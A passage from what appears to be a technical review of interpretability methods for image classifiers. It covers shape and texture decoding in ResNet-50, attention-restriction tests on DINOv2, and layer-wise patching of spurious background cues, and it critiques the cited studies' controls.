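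| ResNet-50 stage | Shape units, ImageNet training | Texture units, ImageNet training | Shape units, stylised training | Silhouette score, ImageNet training | Class score, ImageNet training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

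Stylised training changed the estimated share of shape units almost only in the last two stages. The read-outs found silhouettes well by stage 4, but the class score was still much lower there than at stage 5. A network can therefore encode where an object is before it encodes which class each part belongs to.

Two of Islam and colleagues' own controls make the amount of shape they found in the early stages less surprising than they suggest. A read-out on the last stage of an untrained ResNet-50 had a silhouette score of 48.0, higher than the score for the trained network's first stage. They also estimate that 13.5% of the last-stage units in a BagNet with 9-pixel windows encode shape, compared with 17.0% in ResNet-50. That BagNet cannot detect an object's overall form, so most of the units counted as encoding shape may respond to small contours. Both pictures in the first kind of pair also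 have the same background layout, so a unit that responds to the horizon could be counted as a shape unit.

### From decoding to intervention

To test whether encoded information affects the output, researchers change the network's internal numbers and measure what happens. Islam and colleagues set 300 of the 2,048 units to zero, choosing those most strongly associated with shape. For the network trained on stylised pictures, the class score fell from 53.7 to 25.8, and they conclude that this network relies more on shape units than the ImageNet-trained one does.

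This is weak evidence about how either network classifies pictures. The score came from the added read-out, not from the network's own answers. Removing 300 texture units lowered the score to 27.9, and removing 300 units associated with neither cue lowered it to 30.1, so most of the drop was not specific to shape. The two networks also seem to have been compared with different read-outs. Their starting scores match those Islam and colleagues report elsewhere for a one-layer read-out on the ImageNet-trained network and a three-layer read-out on the other.

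Doshi and colleagues used the anagrams to test the prediction that blocking attention between distant patches reduces a transformer's ability to use the arrangement of parts. They tested DINOv2-B/14, a transformer trained without labels, which passed 61.1% of the anagram pairs. It divides a picture into 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid.

The researchers restricted attention in one block of the network at a time. Each patch could attend either only to patches within one or two steps or only to patches farther away. The class token, an extra element that gathers information for the answer, could always attend to everything. Restricting patches to their neighbours greatly reduced the anagram score, especially when applied in the middle layers. Blocking the neighbours had little or no effect. The same restrictions had much less effect on the supervised ViT-B/16, which had a far lower anagram score.

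Doshi and colleagues conclude that high anagram scores depend on long-range attention in the middle layers. This rules out a purely local algorithm for DINOv2, in which patches exchange information only with their neighbours and the class token collects the results. But a patch in the middle of the grid has only 13 patches within two steps, including itself, so restricting its attention to those patches removes about 95% of its connections, while blocking attention to them removes about 5%. Restricting attention to 13 randomly chosen patches instead would show how much of the drop in scores comes from losing distant connections in particular and how much from losing so many connections.

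In another experiment, which also applies to networks without attention, Doshi and colleagues compared the internal representations of pictures with the same pieces but different animals, and of pictures with different pieces but the same animal. In EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained with text, pictures with the same pieces were more similar in early layers, but pictures with the same animal were more similar in later ones. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained more similar throughout. This fits ResNet-50's low anagram score, although similarity, like decoding, does not show which information determines the network's answer.

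### Exchanging a cue's location layer by layer

For a cue in a known location, such as the background around a bird, researchers can test how its effect changes as the picture passes through the network. Wang and Lu did this in *Inference Dynamics*, a recent preprint whose figures should be treated as provisional. They ran the same classifier on an original picture and on a version without the cue. At one layer, they replaced the original picture's internal numbers at the cue's location with those from the cue-free picture, and let the network finish its calculation:

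*h*(exchanged) = (1 − *M*) × *h*(original) + *M* × *h*(cue-free)

Here *h* is the representation at that layer, and *M* is 1 at the cue's location and 0 elsewhere. They repeated the exchange separately at each layer and measured how far it moved the class score towards the cue-free result:

recovery = [*s*(original) − *s*(exchanged)] / [*s*(original) − *s*(cue-free)]

Suppose a classifier gives "waterbird" a score of 8 with a water background and 5 without it. If an exchange at an early layer lowers the score from 8 to 5.3, the recovery is 2.7/3, or 0.9, so it removes most of the background's effect. If an exchange at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.4, the recovery is 0.2, so by that layer most of the background's influence passes through other parts of the representation.

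Wang and Lu tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, where both the scene and another object are spurious cues. In 86% to 93% of the picture pairs they kept, recovery eventually fell below a threshold and stayed there for several layers. The median starting point of this "lock-in" was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. In most pairs, the difference between the original and cue-free representations began to spread beyond the cue's location before recovery collapsed.

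The result makes it unlikely that these networks keep object and background in separate places and combine them only at the end. In practice, Wang and Lu got worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher when they corrected the representation at the best layer before lock-in than when they corrected it at the best layer after.

The method causes some of the loss of recovery. Wang and Lu did not exchange the class token, which provides the final answer in a standard vision transformer. Changing the other tokens after the last block therefore cannot affect the answer, so recovery must end at zero however the network mixes the cues. The depth at which recovery falls is more informative than the fall itself. The percentages exclude pictures where removing the cue did not clearly lower the class score.

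The measurement also depends on how well the cue-free picture isolates the cue. Wang and Lu discarded pairs with obvious editing artefacts, but a new background can change the contrast around a bird without looking artificial. If a bird stands out against water but is hard to distinguish from the replacement background, the class score will fall partly because the bird is less visible. The formula will count the whole fall as an effect of the water. Exchanging the changed pixels before the first layer would still give a recovery of exactly 1, because it reproduces the cue-free picture, so a perfect score there is not evidence that the pair differs only in the intended cue.
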